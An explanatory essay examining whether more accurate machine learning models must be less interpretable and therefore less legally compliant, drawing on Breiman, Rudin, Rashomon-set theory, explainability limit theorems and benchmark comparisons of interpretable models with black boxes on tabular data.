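# Do more accurate algorithms have to be less intelligible, and so less lawful?

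## What exactly does the claim say?

Banks, courts, hospitals and government offices use algorithms to predict what people will do or what will happen to them, such as whether a borrower will repay, whether a defendant will reoffend, or which tax return deserves an audit. Most of these algorithms are models that a computer has fitted to past cases, a practice called machine learning. Such a model can be a short table of points that a clerk could add up by hand, or millions of numbers that nobody chose or can follow. The law in many countries requires whoever makes such decisions to disclose something about how they make them, or to give the affected person a reason. Lawyers call the second duty reason-giving.

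A common view holds that as algorithms predict better, they become harder to understand and therefore comply less well with the law. *Computer says no* (2018), a blog post from the RSA, a British charity, bluntly argues the technical half of this view. It says that deep learning, the dominant approach in AI, produces models too complex to inspect, so requiring explainable predictions would mean giving it up for far less accurate systems. According to the legal scholar Deeks (2019), algorithms keep adjusting how they weigh their inputs in order to predict better, which makes it difficult to identify how they reached a result, while the law often demands an answer to the question "Why?". Bell (2021) argues that opaqueness and unintuitive correlations threaten core values of administrative law, including that officials judge people individually by announced criteria and that outsiders can review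 the decision.

Put together, these arguments form a chain with three links:

- the accuracy link: a more accurate model has to be more complex;
- the understanding link: a more complex model is less intelligible;
- the compliance link: an organisation that relies on a less intelligible model complies less well with the law.

### The terms

Effectiveness means how well a model does the task people use it for. Researchers usually measure it as predictive accuracy on cases not used to fit the model. A common metric is the AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a bank's model scored five past borrowers for default risk. Two defaulted, with scores of 0.8 and 0.4, and three repaid, with scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. That makes six pairs of one defaulter and one repayer. The defaulter has the higher score in five of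 them (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

The share of correct decisions is a different measure, because it depends on the cutoff score the bank chooses. If the bank refuses everyone who scores above 0.5, it gets three of these five borrowers right, and if it refuses only those above 0.7, it gets four right. Calling an algorithm "more accurate" therefore means little without saying which measure is used.

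Intelligibility is how far a given person can understand how a model reaches its outputs. An interpretable model is one whose structure a person can follow. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Rudin (2018) gives an example that a learning algorithm built from criminal records in Broward County, Florida. The entire model is a short list of rules: it predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences, and it predicts no arrest for everyone else. Rudin doubts that any single definition of interpretability can serve every field, but for tabular data (data in rows and columns, such as credit, court or hospital records) the number of rules or factors is often a useful guide to how interpretable a model is, since people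 can hold only about seven things in mind at once.

A black box is a model whose workings people cannot follow, because it is too complex or its owner keeps it secret. A post hoc explanation comes from a separate method that accounts for a model's output afterwards, without changing the model.

An algorithm can be opaque because it is complex, because it is secret, or because the reader lacks training. A statistician can easily read a regression equation, but the applicant whose loan it decides may not understand it at all. Publishing an algorithm ends the secrecy, and teaching or a competent translator can make up for a lack of training, but none of these helps much if the algorithm is too complex for its own engineers to understand. Only complexity has any connection with accuracy; a company that keeps a simple formula secret, for example, makes it opaque without improving its predictions.

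The distinction matters because much of the standard evidence blurs it. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, draws on more than 130 factors, and its owner treats the formula as a trade secret. Sarid and Ben-Zvi, in *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State*, count it among the "inscrutable" algorithms in public use. But Rudin concludes from the tool's documentation that experts designed COMPAS without any standard machine learning method, and that it would be interpretable if the company published it. In the Broward County data, it also performed about as well as the short rule list above. COMPAS's lack of transparency is a real problem, but it is not evidence that accuracy causes opacity. Sarid and Ben-Zvi also call an algorithm "effectively inscrutable" when an agency will not identify it. That is fair from the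 citizen's point of view, but it doesn't help establish whether the agency could have used an intelligible algorithm instead.

### How each link can fail alone

The link between accuracy and complexity fails wherever a simple model predicts as well as any other. Rudin worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid from messy records, including cable accounts from the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent. Being able to read the results, spot mistakes in the data and process the data again helped far more, and the most accurate predictors the team found were sparse models with meaningful inputs. In such a case, complex models might still be hard to understand, and models that are hard to understand might still break the law, but accurate prediction doesn't require a complex model.

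For a failure of the understanding link, consider a story that the statistician Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, tells about a study of delays in criminal trials. Breiman grew a large decision tree, a model that sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, from Colorado's court records and explained it to the state's judges on an overhead projector. One of the splits singled out "District N" for its long delays. On the way out, Breiman heard one judge tell another that the people in District N had been dragging their feet, as the judge had known all along. The tree was big and the audience had no training in statistics, but its form let them find the part that concerned them. Size alone did not defeat understanding. (Whether people generally do better with small models is an empirical matter, and experiments have tested it.)

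The compliance link fails if the law does not require insight into the model. A contribution to Verfassungsblog, a site for debate on constitutional law, points out that administrative law has never required an account of how an official's brain works. It requires, if anything, reasoning that sets out the legal basis of the decision and helps the person appeal or reapply. Coglianese and Lehr (2019) argue that an agency can meet legal transparency requirements by explaining an algorithm's purpose, design and basic functioning. On either view, a public body could lawfully use the most accurate and least intelligible model available. Even Sarid and Ben-Zvi, who reject the argument from design, exempt models whose outputs a person can check independently. For example, an official can check a face recognition match by comparing the two photographs.

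The claim also needs more than a tendency at each link, because two positive correlations do not guarantee a third. If one quantity correlates with a second at 0.5, and the second with a third at 0.5, the correlation between the first and third can be anywhere from −0.5 to 1. Showing that accurate models tend to be complex, and that complex models tend to cause legal trouble, therefore does not show that accurate models tend to cause legal trouble.

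### Breiman's grades and DARPA's chart

The claimed link between greater accuracy and lower intelligibility owes much of its standing to Breiman's paper, usually known by its subtitle, "The Two Cultures". The paper mainly criticized statisticians' habit of assuming a tidy formula behind the data instead of looking for whatever predicted best. In making this argument, Breiman gave single decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. Random forests, which grow 50 or 100 trees with some randomness in each and combine their votes, got an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. Breiman called this conflict the "Occam dilemma", after the philosophical preference for simple explanations, and advised going for accuracy first and trying to understand afterwards.

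Breiman based the grades on tests in which the forest made fewer errors than the single tree on all ten datasets, though the margin varied widely. The error rate fell from 12.4 to 3.4 per cent for letter recognition and from 5.9 to 2.9 for breast cancer, but only from 25.3 to 24.2 for diabetes. The trees all came from CART, a method from 1984. Rudin objects that such methods use rules of thumb to select questions, and may produce 200 conditions where 5 would have predicted as well. If so, Breiman's table compares a good forest with a mediocre tree, and doesn't show how well the best tree would have done.

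Fifteen years later, in August 2016, DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, invited proposals for a programme on explainable AI, which it launched in May 2017. In the call, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), DARPA asserted an "inherent tension" between predictive accuracy and explainability. The day after the call appeared, Gunning, the programme's manager, showed would-be applicants a chart of this tension in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016). The chart plotted prediction accuracy against explainability for about a dozen families of method, with the explainability scale labelled "notional". In a later article on the programme, *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha called the whole graph notional and wrote only that there "seems to be" a tension.

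Rudin reprinted the chart as a "fictional depiction". It is not based on data, and its axes have no units. A fair version would also have to specify which algorithms it compares, since we can learn little about interpretable models in general by comparing CART from 1984 with deep learning from 2018. These criticisms of the chart are right, but they do not settle whether a fair version would slope the same way.

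Rudin calls it a myth that there is "necessarily" a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, and says that for structured data with meaningful inputs, complex and simple methods often do not differ significantly in performance. Rudin grants that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, but holds that some forms of interpretability can be built into vision models without losing accuracy. Rudin also allows that some high-stakes decision might require a complete black box, but had not met one after work in health care, criminal justice, energy and finance. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) returns to the dilemma after 25 years of faster computers, and argues that another of Breiman's observations, that many different models often fit the same data about equally well, helps to dissolve it.

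### Usually, or necessarily?

Part of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "trade-off". It can mean a correlation between accuracy and opacity across the models people happen to use, or a frontier, which is the best accuracy anyone could achieve at each level of intelligibility on a given task. A trade-off in one sense can exist without the other. Suppose a bank's old points table has an AUC of 0.72 and its new, opaque model has 0.78. The more opaque model is more accurate, so the correlation holds. But if a careful team could rebuild the points table on the same data and also reach 0.78, the frontier is flat, and the gap came from comparing old work with new. Conversely, a survey might find simple and complex models equally accurate only because nobody had yet built a good complex one.

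A(t) is the best accuracy that any model can reach on a task while staying at least as intelligible as level t. Raising t only removes candidate models, so A(t) can never go up. In this narrow sense, requiring intelligibility cannot improve on the best unrestricted model. Readable models helped the team in the grid project to improve its data, but this is consistent with the claim because better data make for a different task. It is still an open question whether A(t) falls in the range that matters to people and courts, and if so, how steeply. There are mathematical results on when it must fall and many measurements of how far it does. Intelligibility has no agreed unit, so each measurement uses a stand-in, such as the number of rules.

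The claim can mean that more accurate algorithms are usually less intelligible across many tasks, or that they are necessarily less intelligible on a given task. Breiman wrote that accuracy "generally" requires more complex methods, and then, without the qualifier, that simple functions do not make the most accurate predictors. The legal scholars Babic and Cohen (2023) claim only that choosing an interpretable model may mean choosing a less accurate one "in some instances". Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023) give the most precise wording in *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. They take the claim to be that for some real-world tasks, increasing a model's performance necessarily decreases its explainability, and vice versa.

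Read that way, the claim is compatible with most of what Rudin says, because a trade-off on some tasks does not imply one on every task, or on the tasks that courts and lenders care about. Crook and colleagues do question Rudin's position. They see no independent reason to expect an accurate simple model in every domain, and they note that even where one exists, finding it may take more time than a developer has. They therefore add time as a third dimension, since a developer with a fixed deadline may face a trade-off that a longer project would shrink. The dispute continues. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Garouani, Mothe and colleagues, 2025) describes one camp that sees an inverse relationship and another that finds it uncommon in practice.

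### Compliance is a threshold

"Varies inversely" suits quantities that change by degrees, but legal compliance is mostly all or nothing. A notice of refusal either meets the statute or doesn't, and a court either upholds a decision or quashes it. Sarid and Ben-Zvi quote the view that judges should defer to officials to the extent that the justification "meets the applicable standard", and that standard varies with the decision. Public bodies in England and Wales have no general duty to give reasons, though statute or common law often imposes one for decisions that affect individuals. An agency can sometimes satisfy the duty with what philosophers call second-order reasons. A defendant's repeated offending is a direct reason to treat them as dangerous, while a second-order reason bears on whether the official should act on that kind of reason. Sarid and Ben-Zvi still think that inscrutable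 algorithms always have a moral drawback, but that drawback can grow by degrees while the decision remains lawful.

Suppose a lender can choose among three models with AUCs of 0.74, 0.76 and 0.77, each harder to follow than the last. Suppose the law requires it to name the main factors behind a refusal, and it can do so for the first two models but not the third. The lender can then lawfully move from the first model to the second, even though the second is less intelligible. It can't lawfully use the third, so obeying the law lowers the highest AUC it can reach by 0.01.

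The claim can then be tested by asking whether, for a particular decision under a particular law, the most accurate model that meets the legal requirement predicts worse than the most accurate model overall, and by how much. If the law requires intelligibility at level t, the difference is the drop in accuracy from the top of the frontier to A(t). The drop is zero if the frontier is flat as far as t, or if the legal duty concerns something other than how the model works.

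The sliding scale can be defended as a scale of legal risk, since a firm with a less intelligible model may well be more likely to lose in court. But that is a prediction about litigation, which depends on judges and regulators as much as on models. The threshold for lawfulness also varies with the user. The same model may be lawful when a shop uses it to recommend shoes and unlawful when an agency uses it to refuse visas, even if its accuracy and intelligibility don't change.

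## Why would a more accurate model be harder to understand?

The usual argument is the one that keeps the frontier A(t) from rising: a demand for intelligibility only removes candidates. Let H be all the models that a computer could fit to a bank's records, and let S be the ones among them that a given reader could follow. The risk of a model is the share of new cases that it gets wrong. Then

lowest risk in H ≤ lowest risk in S

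Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020) build their analysis in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* on this inequality. The proof doesn't depend on intelligibility, and would work equally well if the models in S were chosen by any other criterion.

The two sides are equal whenever some readable model does as well as the best model of any kind. The inequality also compares the best models in each set, which no bank has. A bank has only the model its algorithm selected using a limited number of past cases.

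### Limited data

Dziugaite and colleagues split the risk of a fitted model into two parts. The approximation error is the risk of the best model in the class. The estimation error is the extra risk that comes from choosing a model using only a sample. A larger class can only lower the approximation error, but it often raises the estimation error. With more candidates, one is more likely to fit the quirks of the sample, which statisticians call overfitting.

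Suppose the best readable model has a risk of 20 per cent and the best black box 18 per cent. With 500 past cases, estimation error might add 1 percentage point to the readable model's risk and 5 to the black box's, so the readable model has the lower total risk, 21 per cent against 23. With 500,000 cases and the same two classes of model, both additions nearly vanish, and the black box has the lower risk, about 18 per cent against 20.

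A standard result limits the estimation error to roughly the square root of d/m, where m is the number of past cases and d is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the class can label in every possible way. If m is far larger than d, even for the big class, there is little overfitting to avoid, and requiring a readable model reduces accuracy by the approximation gap. With a moderate m, the same requirement may leave accuracy unchanged or even improve it. Dziugaite and colleagues conclude that almost any relationship between accuracy and interpretability can occur.

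A black box can also have lower estimation error than a readable model. If the larger class contains a nearly perfect model, its estimation error can shrink in proportion to d/m instead of its square root, where d measures the complexity of the class and m is the number of cases. Suppose there are 10,000 cases, a large class with d = 100 that contains such a model, and a readable class with d = 10 that doesn't. Ignoring constants, the estimation error is about 0.01 for the large class and 0.03 for the readable one. The large class then has both lower approximation error and lower estimation error.

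Readable models can also take more computing time to find. A lender might want a rule of the form "refuse if A, or B, or C", where each letter stands for a list of conditions that must all hold. Even when a perfect rule of this kind exists, no algorithm can reliably find a good one in a reasonable time as the number of inputs grows, unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. If an algorithm may instead write its answer as a long list of three-part clauses that must all hold, it can find an equally accurate model efficiently, although it needs more past cases. With 20 yes/no inputs there are up to 64,000 such clauses to choose from, so the answer may be very hard to read. The readable rule would be just as accurate but is hard to find, which gives some mathematical support to Crook and colleagues' point about developers with deadlines.

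### Two inputs and four rows

A more complex model can predict better and still be easy to read. For example, a lender might ask two yes/no questions, with all four combinations of answers equally common. The risk of default is 10 per cent when the answers match and 30 per cent when they differ.

| First answer | Second answer | Risk of default |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 10% |
| No | Yes | 30% |
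| Yes | No | 30% |
| Yes | Yes | 10% |

An additive model gives points for each answer and sums them. Among people who answer yes to the first question, half have a risk of 10 per cent and half have a risk of 30 per cent, so the average is 20 per cent. The average is the same for those who answer no, and the same holds for the second question. Neither answer alone helps predict risk, so the best additive model predicts 20 per cent for everyone and has an AUC of 0.5. No choice of points can do better, because reversing every borrower's answers would leave all the risks unchanged but reverse the ranking that any additive score produces. The AUC would have to stay the same and also become one minus its original value, which is possible only if it is 0.5.

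The four-row table does better. Three quarters of defaulters have answers that differ, compared with 43.75 per cent of repayers. The probability that a random defaulter has a higher predicted risk than a random repayer is therefore 0.75 × 0.5625, or about 0.42. The probability of a tie is about 0.47, and a tie counts as half, so the AUC is about 0.66.

So the additive form lowers AUC by 0.16, and a table that anyone can read fixes the loss. A modeller could also add a third input, "the answers differ", and the additive model would then match the table exactly. A loss of accuracy that seems to come from a model's simplicity can come from how somebody prepared the data.

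The gap between the two models also depends on the measure of accuracy. No group's risk of default reaches 50 per cent, so predicting that every borrower will repay gives the most correct predictions. Both models then get 80 per cent of cases right, and the additive model is as accurate as the other by this measure. Its AUC, however, is no better than if it had ignored both questions.

### From four rows to a million

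Each further yes/no question doubles the number of rows in the table. Six questions make 64 rows, which fit on a page, but 20 make 1,048,576, too many for anyone to read. A short rule may still describe the whole table. Suppose the risk is 30 per cent when the number of yes answers is odd and 10 per cent when it is even. With two questions, this is the same rule as before. A clerk could apply it by counting, and its AUC is again 0.66. But a points table for the 20 answers still has an AUC of 0.5, and so does any decision tree that uses at most 19 answers for each borrower, because knowing 19 answers doesn't help predict whether the number of yes answers is odd.

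A neural network might learn the same rule but store it in thousands of weights. Dziugaite and colleagues treat interpretability as partly a matter of how someone writes a model down, since the same predictions can be expressed obscurely or clearly. If someone managed to translate the network into the sentence about odd numbers, it would be just as accurate.

A counting argument shows that most possible tables have no such sentence. If a coin toss decided whether each of the 1,048,576 rows had a risk of 10 or 30 per cent, there would be 2 to the power of 1,048,576 possible tables. Fewer than 2 to the power of 1,001 rules can be written in 1,000 bits or less, which is about 125 characters of text. So for nearly every table, no short rule reproduces the risks, and the most accurate model has to be unreadable.

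This is the closest the simple theory comes to showing that a more accurate model is necessarily harder to understand, but it assumes that risk in the world follows no pattern. It also ignores how much data is available. A bank with 10,000 past borrowers would have records for fewer than 1 per cent of the rows, so the table would be blank for more than 99 per cent of new applicants. An accurate but unreadable model would exist for such a task, but nobody could fit it. The trade-off matters in practice only if the pattern is too irregular to describe briefly but regular enough to learn from the available cases.

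### Many good models at once

According to *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024), the trade-off arises when the set of accurate models contains no interpretable one. Researchers call the set of nearly best models the Rashomon set, after Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. In symbols, the Rashomon set of a class F with tolerance θ is

{ f in F : L(f) ≤ L(best) + θ }

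where L(f) is the average loss of model f on the training data (for example, the share of cases it gets wrong) and "best" is the model in F with the lowest loss. If the best tree gets 20 per cent of cases wrong and θ is 0.01, the set contains every tree that gets at most 21 per cent wrong. The Rashomon ratio is the share of all models in F that belong to the set.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, argue that when this set of good models is large, it probably contains a simple one. They take a complex class of 100,000 models and draw some at random to form a "simple" class. If 1 per cent of the complex class is good, 526 draws are enough to give a 99 per cent chance that the best model drawn performs close to the best of all 100,000. If only 0.1 per cent is good, 5,156 draws are enough.

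They admit that this set-up is artificial, because nobody chooses simple models at random. Simple models resemble one another, and they can all be inaccurate at once. In the lending example, none of the infinitely many additive scores ranks borrowers better than chance.

A second theorem replaces the lottery with two assumptions: small changes to a model cause only small changes in its loss, and every good complex model has a simple model close to it. If both hold, a large Rashomon set contains many accurate simple models. In Rudin's example, a wiggly curve has smoother curves near it, and if all the curves near it predict well, the smoother ones do too.

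This argument depends mostly on the assumption that a simple model is always close by. If a simple model is close enough to the best complex one, its loss is almost as low, however many other good models there are. A large Rashomon set helps by allowing the simple model to be further away. Semenova and colleagues concede that most of their conditions are hard to check for the methods and data used in practice.

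Practitioners can gauge the size of the Rashomon set only indirectly. The survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) repeats a rule of thumb from Semenova and colleagues that if several very different algorithms perform about equally well, the set is probably large and searching for a simple model is worthwhile. Semenova and colleagues also enlarged classes of trees and polynomials step by step on 52 public datasets. Every time, the training error fell at first and then levelled off, while the share of good models began to shrink. Beyond some point, extra complexity within those families brought almost no improvement.

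### Why noise favours simple models

Good models may be plentiful because outcomes are partly random. Whether a released prisoner reoffends may depend on whether a job turns up, which no court record can foretell. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, trace a path of four steps from such noise to simple models:

1. Noise makes a model's errors more variable. For example, if a model is wrong in 5 per cent of cases and chance then flips 20 per cent of the outcomes, it will be wrong in 23 per cent, and the variance of its errors will rise from about 0.05 to 0.18.
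2. Higher variance widens the gap between performance on past cases and on new ones.
3. The analyst notices the gap when testing on held-out cases, and switches to a simpler class of models.
4. In the simpler class, a larger share of the models is good, so an even simpler one may do.

To test the third step, the team added noise to four real datasets, and the tree depth that did best in validation fell. For the fourth, they computed Rashomon ratios on 19 datasets and found that the ratio dropped as the model class grew more complex. They also proved this for decision trees, under assumptions they consider typical. They acknowledge that the link between noise and large Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) concludes that analysts have to simplify when outcomes are noisy, even if a complex process generated the data.

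The strength of this effect depends on the number of cases. The main term in the bound behind the second step shrinks in proportion to the square root of the number of cases, so a hundred times as much data cuts it to a tenth. A hospital with 2,000 patients may do best with a small decision tree, while a lender with ten million accounts can benefit from a larger model, even if the people in both groups are equally unpredictable.

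The choice of loss also matters, and most of these results measure loss by the number of wrong decisions. In the two-question example, "everyone repays" is wrong in 20 per cent of cases, and so is the full table. The rule therefore belongs to the Rashomon set even with a tolerance of zero. It counts as an accurate simple model, although it treats every applicant alike and so can't help a lender rank them. The team says it is not yet clear how to extend the results to some other kinds of loss.

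Noise isn't enough to guarantee an accurate simple model either. The lending example is very noisy, and additive models still fail on it. The simple class must also be able to represent the complex one well enough, as Rudin states. Whether it can depends partly on what one calls simple. Rudin believes that Breiman had only linear formulas and CART trees in mind, and counts generalised additive models as simple too. These add up one curve per input, so a reader can see each input's effect on a graph. A linear formula has to raise or lower the risk of reoffending by the same amount for each year of age, but a curve can let the risk fall and then level off, as Rudin would expect it to. Some of the accuracy that people think they lose by using simple models is lost because they use straight lines.

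Rudin doesn't extend the argument to images and language. A picture of a chair always contains a chair, so chance hardly affects which label is right, and very complex neural networks dominate such tasks.

### A price in whose currency?

In *The Price of Interpretability*, Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019) show how an analyst can compute the frontier. They break a model into the steps in which a person would read it, such as one factor in a formula or one question in a decision tree. For each number of steps, they look for the most accurate model. The price of interpretability is the accuracy lost by using fewer steps.

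The paper's toy example estimates a child's age from height and weight, which have a correlation of 0.9. Error is the average squared difference between the estimate and the true age. It is 2.04 using neither factor and 0.25 using both. The paper's figures imply that the best formula using height alone has an error of about 0.42, so leaving out weight raises the error by about 0.17.

The number of factors is only part of what makes the formula hard to read. The formula also subtracts points for weight, although heavier children are generally older, because weight matters here only as a correction for height. A reader who starts with the height term has a sensible partial formula, with an error of 1.13, but one who starts with weight has a formula with an error of 4.74, which is worse than no formula. Bertsimas and colleagues therefore also consider how accurate each partial model is, and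 by that standard a longer explanation can be better than a shorter one.

As the researchers make clear, the result measures the accuracy lost under one definition of interpretability, on one dataset and for one class of models. It can show a lender how much accuracy a ten-factor limit would lose on the lender's own records. It can't show that intelligibility in general reduces accuracy, because another definition may reverse which of the same two models counts as more interpretable. Dziugaite and colleagues face a similar limit because they assume a single yes-or-no judgement about each model, which leaves no room for readers who disagree.

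### Limits on how short an explanation can be

Another group of theorems measures complexity by the length of computer programs. The Kolmogorov complexity of a model is the length in bits of the shortest program that gives the same output as the model for every input. Rao (2025) proves in *The Limits of AI Explainability* that any explanation significantly shorter than this must differ from the model on at least one input. If the explanation agreed with the model on every input, it would itself be a program for the model, shorter than the shortest one, which is impossible.

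A rule that differs from the 20-question table in only one row is wrong for about one borrower in a million. Rao gets a larger error only by assuming that the yes/no function is chosen at random. Every short explanation is then almost certain to be wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. Rao states this for explanations nearly as long as the full table, but the proof works only up to about 18 per cent of the table's length. With 20 questions, that still covers any rule shorter than about 24,000 characters. The random function is the coin-toss table again, so this result has the same weakness of describing a world without patterns.

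Rao also considers smooth models, whose output changes no faster than a fixed rate L as the inputs change. An explanation with error δ then needs at most about (L/δ)^d × log(L/δ) bits, where d is the number of inputs. If L/δ is 10, the first factor is 100 for two inputs and ten billion for ten. Rao takes this growth as a reason why models with many inputs are hard to explain, but the formula is an upper limit, so a much shorter explanation may exist. Rao also gives a lower limit, but it can't hold for every smooth model. For example, a score equal to the applicant's income is smooth and takes one line to state, however many other inputs the lender collects. Rao also shows that the growth is much slower when real cases occupy only a small part of the space of possible inputs, as they often do.

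Rao concludes from these results that no system of regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible error in those explanations. He assumes that unrestricted models will be too complex for people to understand. He analyzes how well something simple can imitate a complex model, but does not consider whether the task needs a complex model. The theorem therefore does not constrain a lender that can replace its black box with an equally accurate points table.

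Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, come closer to the original claim, because they include accuracy. Their inequality concerns three averages, all in bits:

- C is the length of the shortest program that produces the true output from the input.
- P is the model's surprise at the true output, which is low if the model had given that output a high probability.
- E is the length of a completely faithful explanation, from which one could compute the model's probabilities to any precision.

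One proof shows that, ignoring some small terms, P + E ≥ C, where P is the model's prediction error, E is the length of a completely faithful explanation, and C is the complexity of the outputs. If the outputs are complicated and the model predicts them well, the explanation has to be long. For images with C at 1,000,000 bits and P at 200,000, it would need about 800,000 bits, or at least 100,000 characters of plain text.

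The theorem puts no limit on predictions of yes/no outcomes, such as credit scores or predictions of reoffending. A program that prints "yes" or "no" takes a few bits whatever the input, so C is tiny and even a very short explanation satisfies the inequality. The theorem can matter for systems that produce text and images if C is large, but Suzuki and Wang say that calculating C is practically impossible. They hypothesize that it is large because text generation worked poorly until very large models arrived. They advise developers to give up on complete faithfulness and explain the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use.

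### What would it take to prove "necessarily"?

Each of these theorems depends on a premise about the task, such as an irregular pattern, a complex model or a complicated output. Mathematics alone can't establish that premise, so none of the theorems shows that a particular court, bank or hospital has to give up accuracy to be understood.

A trade-off between accuracy and intelligibility can be proved for a fixed dataset and a fixed kind of model. Rudin reports that computers can now list all the good small decision trees for a given dataset. If no tree on the list with, say, ten leaves comes within one percentage point of a black box's error on those records, then trees that small must lose accuracy on them. A points table, a set of curves or a sentence like the one about odd numbers might still match the black box. To establish a trade-off for the task itself, someone would have to rule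 out every kind of model that a person could follow and show that the gap persists on new cases. Disproving a trade-off is much easier because it takes only one readable model that predicts as well as the best black box.

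## How much accuracy do interpretable models lose on records about people?

Researchers have mostly tested readable models against black boxes on tabular data, the form most records about people take. In recent tests, the best readable models come within about 0.02 of the black boxes' average AUC, and in one large comparison within about 0.001. Readable models lose more accuracy when they also have to be short.

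### How the models work

A sparse tree is a decision tree with only a few questions and a prediction at each end point, or leaf. The usual algorithm picks the question that best separates the cases, then does the same within each branch, without revising earlier choices. Newer algorithms search for the tree with the best balance of accuracy and size, and can prove that no better one exists. A points table is even simpler. For example, a lender might give two points for an account less than a year old and one for each missed payment, and refuse anyone with four or more points.

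A generalised additive model replaces the points with curves. Suppose a lender's model starts every applicant at −2.0. One applicant's income adds 0.4, their missed payments add 0.9 and the age of their account subtracts 0.3, for a total of −1.0. A fixed formula converts that to a 27 per cent risk of default. Anyone can look up each amount on a graph to see why the risk is so high.

Gradient-boosted trees, the usual black box for tabular data, add up the predictions of hundreds of small decision trees. The first tree makes a rough prediction, and each later tree predicts the errors that remain. Each tree is easy to read, but missed payments may appear in 200 of them, each time combined with other variables, so nobody can tell from reading them how a missed payment affects the prediction overall.

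An explainable boosting machine uses the same method, except that each small tree may use only one input. All the trees that use missed payments then add up to a single curve, so the result is an additive model that a person can read. The algorithm then searches for pairs of inputs that reduce the remaining errors and adds a two-way table for each of the most useful pairs.

Tabular foundation models are the newest black boxes. Their developers train a transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, on millions of artificial tables. A lender then gives the network its past cases and their outcomes, along with a new applicant's details, and the network makes a prediction in one pass, with no further training. Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026) report in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* that the first version of TabPFN, the best-known family,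 could handle 1,000 rows. TabPFN-2.5 handles 50,000 and does as well as complex combinations of models that take four hours to tune.

### Early evidence

In the 1990s a research project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat the others at home. A neural network predicted best, but the researchers decided against using it on patients. A more readable method, trained on the same records, had learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying. Hospitals had been sending pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, so these patients died less often than others. Sending them home because of that pattern could have killed them, and nobody could tell what similar patterns the network had learned.

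In 2015 Caruana, who had trained the network, returned to the problem with several co-authors. They used additive models that included terms for some pairs of inputs, and these predicted about as well as the black boxes they tried. The asthma effect was visible on a graph, and a doctor could remove it from the model. Removing it would make the model safer to use but lower its score on the old records, because the asthma patients in them did survive more often. Accuracy on past records can therefore understate the value of a model that people can correct.

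COMPAS was no more accurate in Broward County than Rudin's short rule list. *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?*, an article in the business school publication INSEAD Knowledge, cites a similar result for a model that uses only age and criminal history. It also describes a simple model of loan default that was just under 1 per cent less accurate than an equivalent black box. The loan example is better evidence about the trade-off, because COMPAS is probably not a machine learning model.

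In the study that the article summarises, the best black box beat the best small model on 62 of 90 datasets, or 69 per cent. This is close to the opposite of the article's main claim, that a readable model could replace a black box without any loss of accuracy on almost 70 per cent of nearly 100 datasets. The difference in accuracy was small on most datasets and very large on a few. The study also limited its readable models to seven rules, nodes or coefficients, which is far stricter than most of the later comparisons.

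### Recent comparisons

Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*, ran one of the most useful tests for this question. It used 24 real datasets on subjects such as credit risk, health, marketing and pricing, plus 16 artificial ones. Krishnamoorthy tuned every model on one part of the data and scored it on another, and also counted the parts that a reviewer would have to inspect. These are the averages for the real datasets:

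| Model | AUC | Parts to inspect |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 0.909 | 3,051 leaves |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.908 | 2,278 table cells |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 0.908 | 1,674 leaves |
| RuleFit | 0.900 | 133 rules and terms |
| Krishnamoorthy's model, version R | 0.900 | 140 patterns and inputs |
| Krishnamoorthy's model, version A | 0.898 | 134 patterns, inputs and pair terms |

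RuleFit grows a set of trees, extracts rules from them and keeps the ones that help most in a weighted sum. Krishnamoorthy's model is also a weighted sum, with a cap on the number of terms. Unlike many compact models, it checks pairs of inputs before discarding inputs that look useless on their own.

Explainable boosting scored about 0.001 lower than one kind of boosted tree and no lower than the other. It has as many parts as they do, but the count makes it look harder to read than it is. Its cells are points on curves, and a reader can take in a curve of 100 cells at a glance, while leaves from different trees have no such order. Cutting the model to about 130 parts lowered its score by roughly another 0.01.

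Across all 40 datasets, version A trailed the boosted trees by 0.012 to 0.013. The difference isn't statistically significant once Krishnamoorthy corrects for multiple comparisons, but it would be wrong to treat it as zero. LightGBM did better than version A on 26 datasets and worse on 13.

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared sixteen interpretable methods on 216 real datasets, and explainable boosting also came first there. Nine methods predicted quantities, such as prices, on 137 datasets, and the other seven predicted yes/no outcomes on the remaining 79. The comparison included no black-box models, so it can't show how much accuracy interpretable models lose. It does suggest that any fair test of the trade-off should include explainable boosting, which many older tests left out.

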